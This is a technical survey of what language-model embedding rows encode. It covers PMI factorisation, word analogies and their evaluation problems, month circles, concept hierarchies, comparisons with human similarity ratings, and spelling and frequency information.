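Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, "cat" occurs 50 times as the word, "purr" occurs 40 times as the context word, and 20 pairs contain both. Chance would predict 50 × 40 / 1,000 = 2 such pairs. The actual number is ten times higher, so the PMI is ln 10, or 2.30. With k = 5, the algorithm makes up 250 false pairs for "cat", and about 4 per cent of them, or 10, contain "purr". With 20 real pairs and 10 false ones, the best dot product is ln (20 / 10) = 0.69, which equals the PMI minus ln 5.

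This calculation assumes that the algorithm draws false context words in proportion to their frequency, that training finds the optimum, and that each dot product can take its best value without affecting the others. The last assumption fails in practice because a vocabulary of 100,000 words has ten billion pairs, and vectors of 300 numbers can't fit them all. Training therefore only approximates the best values. For pairs that never occur together, the formula gives the logarithm of zero, which is negative infinity, so no finite vectors can reach it.

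*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) avoids PMI's infinite values by using a related measure. This measure subtracts a pair's chance probability from its actual probability, then divides the result by the average of the two probabilities. For "cat" and "purr" this gives 0.018/0.011 = 1.64. The measure always lies between −2 and 2, and it is close to PMI for pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts.

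Either way, the row for "cat" is a compressed list of how strongly "cat" is associated with every other word in the vocabulary. Words with similar lists tend to get similar rows, though, as noted earlier, the dot products alone don't determine the angles between rows.

### Why differences between rows line up

In word2vec's famous analogy, subtracting the row for "man" from the row for "king" and adding the row for "woman" gives a vector close to the row for "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a model in which each word is a set of binary attributes, such as royal or not royal. Each attribute independently multiplies the probability that two words occur together by some factor.

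Suppose that sharing a gender multiplies the probability by 1.5 and differing in gender by 0.5, and that the factors for royalty are 1.8 and 0.2. With the context word "prince", the numbers are these:

| Word | Royalty factor | Gender factor | Product | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| queen | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| man | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| woman | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.30 |

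The PMI of "king" exceeds that of "queen" by 1.10, and the PMI of "man" exceeds that of "woman" by the same amount. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the royalty term cancels when one word's PMI is subtracted from the other's within each pair. The same cancellation happens for every context word, so the list of PMI values for "king" minus the list for "queen" equals the list for "man" minus the list for "woman". The products themselves differ by 1.8 in one pair and 0.2 in the other. On Wikipedia text, vectors built from the logarithms completed more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios.

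Compressing such a table into rows preserves these differences. The best short vectors come from the table's leading eigenvectors, the patterns across words that account for most of it. Korchinski and colleagues prove that in their model these patterns depend only on the attributes, each of which contributes its own term. In real text the leading patterns vary widely in strength, whereas earlier theories assumed that word vectors spread evenly in all directions of a semantic space, which would make the patterns equally strong.

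Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that the analogy for a pair such as "king" and "queen" still holds when every passage containing both words is removed from the corpus. The attribute model explains this because the gender of "king" affects its co-occurrence with thousands of words, so deleting a few cells of the co-occurrence table hardly changes the leading patterns. The rows therefore don't need to store the relation between "king" and "queen" as a separate fact. Real words don't have perfectly independent yes-or-no attributes, but in simulations the analogies still held despite added noise and the removal of most of the vocabulary.

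### Circles of months and trees of species

Some attributes are continuous. Karkada and colleagues found that in Wikipedia, the strength of association between two month names depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year. January is associated with March about as strongly as June is with August. A table of associations with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its leading patterns. The first two coordinates of month number m are then proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which places the twelve months on a circle in calendar order. Further coordinates have faster waves with smaller amplitudes. Years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve. The curve has kinks around the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles.

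The circle of months doesn't depend on the months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues took a table of associations among 25,000 words, set those between months to the level expected by chance, and left the rest unchanged. The months still formed a circle in the right order in the resulting vectors of 1,000 numbers. The information came from words like "ski" and "beach", which go with some seasons more than others. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers left "May" out of most of these analyses because its vector also reflects its use as a verb.

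Nava and Wyart (2026) give a similar account of categories in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They found that the association between nouns falls off roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They proved that on a regular tree with this property, the leading patterns separate large branches before small ones. Among words for organisms, one pattern separates plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Vectors built from Wikipedia-style word counts showed this order in many parts of WordNet.

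Neither paper tests the input rows of a language model on their own. For Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues used vectors from the residual stream, after the layers had processed prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Nava and Wyart used the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2B, which matched their predictions much more closely than versions with shuffled words did. Their result applies to input rows only where one matrix serves as both E and U.

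Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful for the model's function "but is not driven by it". Their evidence shows that a model can develop this geometry without a special mechanism for categories, but not that the geometry arises independently of function, at least in a transformer. A transformer's embedding rows change only in response to prediction errors, and word counts can shape them because they help the model predict.

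### What a transformer's rows learn first

A transformer has no fixed table of word pairs to factorise. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, worked out which statistics of the text enter the gradient of an input row instead. The simplest route from a row to a prediction is the residual stream itself, which carries the row for the current token straight to U. Let r_α be how often token α occurs, P(ν | α) the probability that token ν comes next, and u_ν the row of U for ν. Along this route, the correct answers pull the row for α in the direction

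r_α Σ P(ν | α) u_ν, summed over all tokens ν

The words that follow a token in the text pull its row in one direction, and the model's predictions pull it in the opposite direction, so the pulls cancel when the predictions match the text. If similar words follow "Monday" and "Tuesday", the pull from those words moves the two rows in similar directions.

Attention and feed-forward layers add statistics that involve more of the context. Yao and colleagues call these "signatures" of a token and rank them by order. The order-zero signature is the distribution of the correct answer when the token is present. The order-one signature is the joint distribution of the answer and one other context token, and each further order adds another.

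The low orders provably dominate at first if the initial weights are small enough, with a standard deviation of d^(−γ) for γ greater than 1/2. Each additional context token multiplies the corresponding gradient term by another small embedding value, so with d = 128 and γ = 1, each step up in order shrinks the term by a factor of about 128, apart from constants. This disadvantage disappears as the weights grow. The proof is for a small feed-forward network that adds up its input rows, and it does not establish a clear ordering for larger initial weights.

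In their addition task, for example, the network learns to add two numbers from 1 to 20. When one of the numbers is 5, the answer is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 25, and when it is 6, anything from 7 to 26. These distributions share 19 of their 20 answers, so their cosine similarity is 0.95. The similarity for 5 and 15 is only 0.5. After 100 passes through the data, the cosines between the rows had the same pattern, and the numbers lay in order of size. Multiplication instead produced groups such as 3, 6 and 12, which differ only by factors of two.

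In a longer run with numbers up to 40, the rows for odd and even numbers later moved apart. This pattern comes from the first-order signature. To get the answer 12, 5 needs an odd partner and 6 needs an even one, a difference that shows up only when answers and partners are counted together. Yao and colleagues report that the first-order signature matched the late rows better than the zeroth-order one. That comparison is a little uneven, because they fitted a weight for each context token, and with equal weights the first-order signature reduces to the zeroth-order one. It is better evidence of change in the rows that their match with the zeroth-order signature fell.

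The order in which rows learn statistics can also slow training. In addition modulo M, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by M, the zeroth-order signature can be useless. For example, with numbers from 1 to 20 and M = 4, every remainder is equally likely whatever the first number is. The network needed thousands of passes to learn the task for M = 4, 5, 10 and 20, which all divide 20, but typically only a few hundred for other values.

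Results from a real language model are less detailed. Yao and colleagues trained a transformer of about 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens, mostly Chinese and English text, with some code and mathematics. For the 200 most frequent tokens, they compared the cosines between rows with the cosines between the tokens' next-token distributions. The correlation quickly rose from near zero to a peak, then settled at a lower level. The theory predicts this pattern, but the 200 most frequent tokens probably include few words with rich meanings. The listed training settings also omit the size of the initial weights, so it is unclear whether the model met the proof's assumption.

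They also examined the corpus's next-token distributions without using a neural network. In these counts, the weekdays already form a cycle, the numbers lie roughly in order, and colours, countries, family roles and programming languages form separate groups. Finding the same weekday cycle in a model's embedding rows therefore doesn't show that the model learned how weeks are organised. The cycle may only reflect which words tend to follow "Monday" and "Tuesday".

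Attention also affects how much training changes a row. In one task, each sequence had one number that determined the answer and seven irrelevant ones. The model soon gave the irrelevant numbers almost no attention, and their rows hardly changed after that. A transformer's row therefore summarises its token's contexts with more weight on those where the token affected the prediction.

A model may be unable to use its embedding rows even when they are well organised. On the modular addition task, a model with only an attention layer developed rows with a clear mathematical structure but failed to solve the task, while the feed-forward network solved it. That network learned faster when Yao and colleagues fixed its rows in advance to values computed from the first-order signature. Fixed random rows also did better than trainable ones early on, because they kept the numbers distinct while the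 trainable rows were collapsing towards a single direction.

### Opposite meanings in similar contexts

Even if a row encodes its token's contexts, antonyms make it hard to conclude that it also encodes the word's meaning. "Hot" and "cold" both appear with "water", "weather" and "too", so someone who knew only the surrounding words could easily take them for near-synonyms. People also often use the two in the same sentence. In the version of word2vec that Karkada and colleagues analyse, the dot product of two rows approximates the association between the words themselves, which would bring the rows for "hot" and "cold" closer still.

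Suppose that in the attribute model, "hot" and "cold" share 19 of 20 attributes, and all attributes count equally in the rows. Each shared attribute adds 1 to the dot product and the other subtracts 1, so the cosine similarity is 18/20 = 0.9. Any other two words that differ in one attribute also get 0.9, however trivial the difference. The distance between the rows for "hot" and "cold" therefore doesn't show that they are opposites, although a linear classifier could still separate them by the attribute that differs.

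Whether training writes the opposition between two antonyms into their rows depends on how much that opposition affects the rest of the text. Yao and colleagues describe a task in which two tokens are pure antonyms. Each input has two random numbers and a token, a or b, where a asks for the larger number and b for the smaller. Both tokens occur with the same pairs of numbers, so only the answers distinguish them, with large answers more common after a and small ones more common after b. With numbers from 1 to 10, the cosine between the two answer distributions is only about 0.5. Adding the zeroth-order signatures of the three input tokens and choosing the answer with the highest total is enough to solve the task.

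Ordinary antonyms fall somewhere in between. After "The soup was too hot, so she", the text is more likely to say that she waited than that she used the microwave. With "cold" in place of "hot", the microwave is more likely. The error signals at the two words differ in such passages, and training can make their rows differ as a result. In "hot water" and "cold water", the next word is the same, so the signals are probably much more alike. Each row then has a large component that the two words share and a smaller one that separates them.

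Some distinctions may be harder to learn from text. If the associations between months depended only on the interval between them, replacing each month with the next would leave the table of associations unchanged. The table would show the months' order but not which one is January. Words like "ski" identify individual months because they tend to appear with particular ones. Fewer words distinguish "left" from "right" in this way, though some do, since most people are right-handed and the two words have different uses in politics. An embedding row can record the parts of a word's meaning that affect which other words people use, and these probably make up a large part of most words' meanings.

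## How embedding rows compare with human judgements of words

If a row summarises its word's contexts, and words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, the arrangement of the rows should partly match people's judgements of the words. For years, researchers tested this mainly with analogies. Mikolov and colleagues popularised the test in 2013 with 19,544 questions in 14 categories, including capital cities, currencies, plurals and comparatives. A typical question is "man is to king as woman is to what?", with "queen" as the expected answer.

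### Analogies and the excluded question words

To answer this question, a program computes king − man + woman from the three words' rows. The result almost never equals a row exactly, so the program picks the word whose row has the highest cosine similarity with it. The standard program also excludes the three words in the question, and much of the test's apparent success depends on this exclusion.

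Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the exclusion of the question's own words for word2vec vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. The nearest word was then the last word of the question ("woman" in this example) in 93 per cent of cases and the second word ("king") in another 5 per cent. So at most 2 per cent of the answers can have been right, compared with about 60 per cent with the exclusion. The drop is smaller for some other vectors. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) found that accuracy fell from 74 to 21 per cent for vectors trained on Google News, and from 75 to 47 per cent with a variant of the formula that multiplies similarities instead of adding them.

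A person taking the test would also rule out the words in the question, as Linzen acknowledges. But when the program excludes them by rule, its correct answers are weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

An irrelevant offset (the difference between two rows) can lead to the right answer. Suppose "dog" has the row (3, 1, 0), "dogs" has (3, 2, 0), and the offset from "cat" to "cats" is (0, 0, 3). Adding that offset to "dog" gives (3, 1, 3), whose cosine similarity is 0.73 with "dog" and 0.70 with "dogs". If the program may not answer "dog", it answers "dogs", provided no other word is closer. Subtracting the offset would give the same two cosines, so its direction contributes nothing.

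Linzen found that some analogy questions can be answered without the offset between word vectors. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of the last question word was right 70 per cent of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45 per cent of the time. The offsets do contribute something, since adding them beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by 33 to 42 percentage points across all categories, depending on the vectors. Their contribution varies a lot, and the vectors with the lowest overall score had the largest advantage over the baseline. Reversing the questions also changed the results, although the offset is the same in both directions. Going from a US city to its state worked 69 per cent of the time, but going from the state to the city worked only 17 per cent of the time, presumably because each state has many cities.

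Excluding the question words from the possible answers has also misled people about social bias. A well-known example is "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", but the program could not have returned "doctor" because it was a question word. When Nissim and colleagues removed that restriction, the program returned "doctor". They agree that word vectors contain human biases, which other methods have shown, but they think analogies are a poor way to measure them. Researchers also choose which answers to report. For one published analogy, Nissim and colleagues found that the reported word ranked, on average, 7,172nd among the candidates.

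### Irregular offsets

In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) repeated the test on BATS, a harder set of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. With GloVe vectors and the usual exclusion, accuracy was 0.59 for inflections such as "strong" and "stronger", 0.26 for facts about the world such as capitals, and 0.08 for derived words such as "home" and "homeless". The method worked best when the answer was already close to the question words. For example, they tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using the offsets of ten other pairs, such as "tell" and "retell". Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. The others gave words like "marries", "marrying" and "fiancée", often by a small margin.

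Rogers and colleagues conclude that the test mostly measures whether a set of vectors happens to place the words from the test's chosen relations close together. No set can do this for every relation, because each word takes part in many. They also doubt that every question has a single answer. For example, if a trout goes with a river, a lion might go with a den, a savanna or a zoo.

A low analogy score does not mean that the information is missing from the vectors, because a classifier can often find it when adding offsets fails. Rogers and colleagues tried a method that learns from examples what the answers have in common. For the pair "king" and "queen", it learns a class from words such as "sister" and "wife", then looks for a word near "king" that also belongs to that class. This method was much more accurate than adding offsets, and allowing the question words as answers made almost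 no difference to its accuracy. It can't handle synonyms, because their answers have no class in common.

### Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, studied whether offsets are regular separately from the problems of the test. They found that the offsets are long enough to matter, about as long as the word vectors themselves, but that offsets for the same relation aren't similar enough in direction.

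Even if offsets point in somewhat similar directions, the vectors may not encode a relation. If countries lie in one region and capital cities in another, the offset from France to Beijing will point roughly the same way as the offset from China to Ottawa. In word2vec, the offsets for true pairs in the category of facts about the world had an average cosine of 0.20 with one another, compared with 0.26 for offsets between words from mismatched categories of the same type.

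For each relation, Fournier and colleagues therefore computed the cosines between the offsets of the true word pairs, then re-paired the words at random and computed the cosines again. Their score is the probability that a cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs. It is 0.5 if the vectors encode only the two classes of words, and 1 if the true pairs always have more parallel offsets. They also applied the test to the input rows of two transformers, BERT and GPT-2.

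| Type of relation | Example | word2vec | BERT's rows | GPT-2's rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | strong, stronger | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Derivation | home, homeless | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Facts about the world | Athens, Greece | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Relations of meaning | sofa, couch | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The transformers' rows encode grammatical relations fairly consistently, but for the two semantic types GPT-2's rows are barely distinguishable from chance. The rows also do badly on the ordinary analogy test for facts about the world. Even with the question words excluded, BERT's rows got 4 per cent right and GPT-2's got 1 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for word2vec. The famous "king" and "queen" result may therefore not carry over to a language model's embedding matrix. These figures are averages over ten relations of each type, so a single relation such as gender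 may score higher.

The attribute model, which explains why differences between rows can line up, predicts that they are exactly parallel under ideal conditions. In real vectors, the differences between inflected forms of a word come closest to this. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) accepts that the regularities are real, but argues that the standard test measures them so poorly that explaining a high score on it would not be very informative.

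### RoBERTa's clusters and five kinds of rating

Grindrod and Grindrod sorted RoBERTa's rows into 200 clusters without using offsets. They set aside 74 of the clusters and listed 67 as semantic, which leaves 59 others. Many clusters group words by form, such as capital letters, part of speech, or endings like "-ing" and "-ed".

Some of the 67 semantic labels are hard to dispute. The words nearest the centre of the cluster for family relations are "mother", "father", "dad", "parents" and "mom". Other labels fit less closely. The words nearest the centre of the "Commerce" cluster are "transformation", "implementation", "reduction", "evaluation" and "inception", and "abstract nouns ending in -ion" would describe them at least as well. Those nearest the centre of the "Claims" cluster are "problems", "initiatives", "incidents", "restrictions" and "discussions", all plural abstract nouns.

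Grindrod and Grindrod assigned the labels by inspecting the clusters themselves. They don't describe using blind raters or a chance baseline, which matters because people can find a theme in many arbitrary groups of words. A better test would be to show raters several words from a cluster and an intruder of the same part of speech and similar frequency, then count how often they spot the intruder. The raters would almost certainly succeed with the family words, but the total might well be lower than 67.

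The second half of the study is less subjective. Grindrod and Grindrod matched published ratings for five attributes to tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary, using each rating only once even when a word had several tokens.

| Attribute | What it measures | Rated tokens | Clusters that differ from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | how pleasant the word is | 8,751 | 27 |
| Concreteness | whether it refers to something perceptible | 12,334 | 60 |
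| Iconicity | whether its form resembles its meaning, as in "boom" | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | how much it is like a swear word | 1,085 | 6 |
| Age of acquisition | the age at which people learn it | 10,574 | 36 |

For each attribute, they divided the ratings into bands and counted how many of a cluster's words fell into each. They then calculated how likely those counts would be if the cluster were a random sample of all the rated words. With m words, counts C₁, C₂ and so on, and overall proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability is

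m! / (C₁! C₂! …) · p₁^C₁ · p₂^C₂ · …

For cluster 172, which contains words like "horrible" and "disgusting", the natural logarithm of this probability is about −355, compared with around −20 for typical random samples of the same size. A cluster counted as sensitive to an attribute if fewer than 5 in 100,000 random samples had a probability as low as the cluster's.

With 200 clusters and five attributes, there are 1,000 tests, and chance alone should produce only about 0.05 false positives among them. Grindrod and Grindrod still discount two of the six taboo clusters because each had only one rated word. They are also sceptical of the iconicity results, which might reflect how many syllables the words have.

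A larger problem is that they drew the random samples from all the rated words, without matching them for part of speech or frequency. Two of the clusters contain words ending in "-ly", most of which are adverbs. Adverbs tend to be abstract, so such a cluster could pass the concreteness test even if its rows encoded only grammatical information. Frequency causes a similar problem for age of acquisition, because people tend to learn common words earlier.

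The results for valence are harder to explain away, because the clustering separated some unpleasant adjectives from pleasant ones that fit into many of the same sentences. "Horrible" and "ridiculous" are in cluster 172, while "incredible" and "fantastic" are in cluster 175. So training can place at least some opposites in different parts of the space, but another cluster has both "sadness" and "excitement" near its centre. Most clusters had no unusual distribution of valence, and knowing an average word's cluster reveals little about how pleasant the word is.

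### The argument against meaning eliminativism

Grindrod and Grindrod use these results to argue that meaning eliminativism, a label they take from the philosopher François Recanati, is wrong. They suggest that if a language model did not need fixed word meanings, its rows might be mere placeholders. But the rows contain semantic information, even though nothing in the architecture required it.

The clusters show that the rows aren't semantically empty, but not that the model needs the information in them, and the philosophers' claim was closer to saying that stored meanings are redundant. An eliminativist might also object that a summary of a word's past contexts isn't a fixed meaning, and that the model still has to construct the meaning from the present context. Cluster analysis can't settle that objection, because it is partly about how to use the word "meaning".

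Because RoBERTa's matrix also serves as its output matrix, a cleaner test of the input rows needs models that keep the two separate.

### Comparing distances with people's judgements

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, studied two such models, Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. The models' developers had released checkpoints (copies saved during training), and Papadimitriou and Prince analysed 153 for Pythia and 186 for OLMo.

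They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It makes it possible to compare things as different as rows of numbers and people's ratings, because it only uses the distances between items within each set. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of words that have both embedding rows and human ratings or labels.
2. Calculate the distance between the rows for each pair of words.
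3. Derive a distance for each pair from the human data, so that a high similarity rating becomes a small distance.
4. Calculate how well the two lists of distances agree.

For the last step, they used Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the distances. Suppose people judge "car" and "truck" most similar, "car" and "road" less similar, and "car" and "cup" least similar. If the corresponding distances between rows are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, the two rankings match on two of the three comparisons and differ on whether "road" or "cup" is closer to "car". Kendall's τ is then (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and unrelated rankings have a value near 0.

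Papadimitriou and Prince measured the distance between two rows by ranking the coordinates within each row and correlating the ranks. Adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't affect this measure, so it avoids the problem that LayerNorm creates for raw cosines. But the measure depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the whole model would change it. This dependence probably matters little here, because the results for word similarity were nearly the same with cosine and Euclidean distances.

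The human data included SimLex-999, with similarity ratings for 999 word pairs from 500 people, and WordSim-353, with 353 pairs rated by 13 to 16 people each. Papadimitriou and Prince used only pairs in which both words were single tokens. For grammar, they set the distance between two words to 0 if the words shared a part of speech and 1 otherwise. They did the same with Wiktionary tags and with VerbNet's verb classes, which group verbs that take the same kinds of arguments. As a control, they put random words into groups that matched VerbNet's in number and size. Any correlation with these random groups would come from the grouping itself.

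Agreement with human similarity ratings rose quickly, and for SimLex it was close to its final level within 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. The grammatical measures also peaked early, and Papadimitriou and Prince put the overall peak at about 15 per cent of training. In Pythia, agreement with each grammatical classification then settled at a somewhat lower level, but in OLMo agreement with part of speech kept rising. The grammatical correlations were lower than the semantic ones throughout. The grammatical classifications give only distances of 0 and 1, which can't closely match the finely graded distances between rows, so the lower correlations don't mean that the rows contain less grammar.

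### Similar words and related words

Distances between Pythia's embedding rows match human judgements of similarity much better than judgements of relatedness. "Car" and "truck" are similar, whereas "car" and "road" are related but not alike. Pythia's final rows had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings on the part of WordSim that tests similarity, but 0.21 on the part that tests relatedness. GloVe's correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. The gap is larger for Pythia because its rows match relatedness much worse than GloVe's do, not because they match similarity better.

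This may be because the two models learn from different kinds of context. GloVe counts which words occur near each other, and "car" and "road" often do. A transformer can use attention to connect "car" with "road" when both are in the text, so their rows don't need to be as close. Training can instead bring together the rows of words that could replace each other in a sentence. Linzen's results for word2vec fit this explanation, though they don't test it directly. Vectors trained with a window of two words on either side did better on verb forms than those trained with a window of ten (70 against 44 per cent in one category), but worse on matching US cities to states (42 against 68 per cent).

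### Rare words and later training

The rows can keep changing after the early plateau. Papadimitriou and Prince also compared the distances at each checkpoint with those at the end of training. Among the 1,000 most frequent words, the top 100 settled much sooner than the others. Each occurrence of a rarer word changed its row more, but rarer words occurred far less often.

After training, the distances between rarer words still correlated with the distances between their random starting values. Only the 100 most frequent words had lost all trace of their random start. This would be expected if a row changes only when its token occurs, but it is surprising that the effect extends to words ranked between 101 and 1,000, which are fairly common. Two rows may therefore be slightly closer together or further apart because of their random starting values, which would weaken any agreement with human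 ratings.

After the first 20,000 steps, the word pairs that moved closest together were mostly technical nouns and their plurals, such as "redshift" and "redshifts" or "qubit" and "qubits". The spellings "tumours" and "tumors" also moved together. The largest decreases in distance were much greater than the largest increases (0.476 against 0.176). Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that the model was still learning what these words mean, and that the forms of each word moved closer together because they mean nearly the same thing.

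This suggests that the plateau at 15 per cent is partly due to the tests. They included only words that were single tokens and had human ratings, and most such words are common. Scores on a test set full of technical terms might have kept improving for much longer.

### What agreement can show, and the controls it needs

If distances between rows correlate with human ratings more strongly than a fair control would, the rows contain information related to those ratings. Even perfect agreement would not show that the finished model uses that information. Pythia and OLMo have separate input and output matrices, so the earlier argument about gradients suggests that the semantic structure in their input rows helped prediction at some point in training. Only editing the rows could show whether the finished models still depend on that structure.

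Word frequency is the most important factor to control for. Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that they can't separate its effects from those of some other factors they tested. Their random groups match the verb classes in size, but words in a verb class may also have similar frequencies, while words in a random group won't. A stronger analysis would match the groups for frequency, part of speech and spelling, or estimate how much agreement remains after accounting for them. Matched controls would also help with the RoBERTa clusters.

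Researchers can also test an untrained matrix with the same tokenizer to see how much agreement comes from the choice of words or the method of analysis. If researchers fit a classifier or rescale the columns to match human ratings, they need to test the result on words they didn't use for fitting.

How impressive a correlation is also depends on how well people agree with one another. A correlation of 0.56 would be impressive if one half of the raters predicted the other half at 0.60, but less so if they did at 0.90. Some human judgements can't match any set of distances, because people may find one thing more like another than the other way round, whereas the distance between two rows is the same in both directions. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, found evidence of similar geometric limits when they compared word vectors with human judgements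 of how alike two relations are. Training on more text won't remove a limit that comes from the geometry, although a model's later layers could still treat the two directions differently.

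## Spelling, frequency and other non-semantic content of the rows

Trained rows contain a good deal of information about spelling and frequency, and both can make rows agree with human judgements for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Listing a word's nearest neighbours is one simple way to see this, and people often use the same method to show that the rows capture meaning.

### The nearest neighbours of "run"

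*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) looks up the nearest neighbours of 20 words in the input rows of six open models, which range from 135 million to 671 billion parameters. In the largest, DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest neighbours of "run" are all versions of the same word, with a capital letter, a leading space or a full stop in front. The list for Llama 3.2 1B is much the same. "Running", "runner" and "ran" are not in the top five.

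Before comparing rows, Shravan subtracted the mean of all the rows in the vocabulary from each row. This mean-centring removes a component that the rows share and that would otherwise raise all the cosines. Shravan then took the five rows with the highest cosine similarity to the probe word. For words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, Shravan used the average of the pieces' rows as the probe.

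The score, "loose morph@5", is the share of these five neighbours that are a different word once capitals, spaces and surrounding punctuation are ignored. If the neighbours of "run" were "Run", "RUN", ".run", "_run" and "walk", the score would be 0.2. Both "running" and any unrelated token would count as different words, so random rows score 1.00. The trained rows averaged 0.54, which means nearly half of the neighbours were the probe word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. Scores ranged from 0.45 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.65 for DeepSeek-V3.

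That average depends heavily on the choice of words. Shravan used four families of five words: forms of "run", "compute" and "magnet", and words ending in "-tion". Some of the "magnet" words share a token after splitting, which distorts their similarities, and Shravan reports a milder version of this problem for "compute". Without these two families the score falls to 0.32, but that figure comes from just ten words and 300 neighbours across all six models. The paper is also a single-author preprint that proposes replacing learned rows with vectors computed from a token's bytes, so Shravan has some interest in finding fault with learned rows. Still, the basic observation is easy to check, because the models' weights and Shravan's scripts are public. It is probably right for common words like "run", but it is much less certain how far it extends to rarer words or other languages.

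The cut-off at five also affects the result, because a common word can have five or more typographic variants in the vocabulary, enough to fill the list and hide its other neighbours. Shravan also trained a small model of 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens and examined ten neighbours for each of 48 words. In that model, 90 per cent of the neighbours were different words. The neighbours of "nation" included "world", "population" and "regime" as well as "Nation". The longer list explains part of the difference, but typographic variants may also become close neighbours only after much more training. Grindrod and Grindrod's clusters contain about 250 tokens on average, so a word's closest few neighbours could be typographic variants of it even if the next few hundred share a theme.

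These neighbours are consistent with reading the rows as meanings. "Run" and "run" usually mean the same thing and appear in similar contexts, whereas "ran" fits into different sentences, so by Harris's argument their rows should be closer to each other than to the row for "ran". But the lists aren't strong evidence for meaning, since rows that contained only spelling could also produce them. Pairs like "apple" and "Apple", or "rust" and "Rust", would make a better test, because the capital often changes the meaning. These pairs should be further apart than "run" and "Run" if the rows reflect use, but about as close if they reflect only spelling.

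### Recovering a token's letters

The tokenizer replaces "cat" with a number before the model processes it, so nothing in the input shows that the word contains a "c". Even so, Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, recovered the complete spelling of many tokens from their rows. They trained a small network on 32,000 tokens to write out a token's letters one at a time from its row, then tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8 per cent of the test tokens perfectly from the rows of RoBERTa-large and 32.9 per cent from those of GPT-2 Medium. With random vectors in place of the rows, it spelled none correctly.

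Some of this success came from similar tokens in the training set. A network that has learned to spell "dog" can more easily spell "dogs" if the two rows are close together, and typographic variants make this even easier. Itzhak and Levy therefore removed the 20 nearest neighbours of every test token from the training set, along with any token that shared its dictionary form. Accuracy fell to 17.7 per cent for RoBERTa-large and 16.5 per cent for GPT-2 Medium, still far above the control, on a strict test where one wrong letter counts as a failure.

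Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a separate classifier for each letter, with equal numbers of tokens that did and didn't contain it, and kept all forms of a word together in either the training or the test data. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, they reported an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 93.7, against about 50 for random vectors.

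That figure is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that it matches only the result for the letter "z", and Kaushal and Mahowald report scores of 83 to 86 for the vowels "a", "e", "o" and "u". Sato and Sasano repeated the test for all letters and matched the lengths of the tokens with and without each letter, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. Accuracy was then 84.0 per cent for GPT-J, 75.5 for GPT-2 and 67.1 for BERT, where guessing would give 50, so the rows clearly contain some information about letters.

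### How spelling gets into the rows

A token's grammatical category helps predict some of its letters. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that about 12 per cent of American English words contain a "y", compared with 85 per cent of adverbs, so if a row shows that its token is an adverb, the token probably contains a "y". But classifiers given only grammatical and named-entity labels reached an F1 score of at most 61, so the spelling information in the rows must also have other sources.

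Variation in how the tokenizer splits words is probably one reason the rows encode spelling. GPT's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" with a space in front, but without the space it splits the word into "d" and "ictionary". The misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". A model can predict text better if it treats these sequences alike, and learning the letters in each token is a general way to do so. Kaushal and Mahowald tested this idea with a simple word2vec model. Splitting 5 per cent of the words in unusual ways raised the F1 score from 63.2 to 66.0. Splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3, perhaps because each token then occurred too rarely in the small training corpus.

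The rows can encode information about letters even when the training text contains no words. Sato and Sasano trained small GPT-style models on text in which every letter had been replaced with a random one, chosen anew at each occurrence. When each string between spaces was one token, the classifiers scored exactly 50 per cent, as expected. With an ordinary tokenizer, they scored 58.2 per cent.

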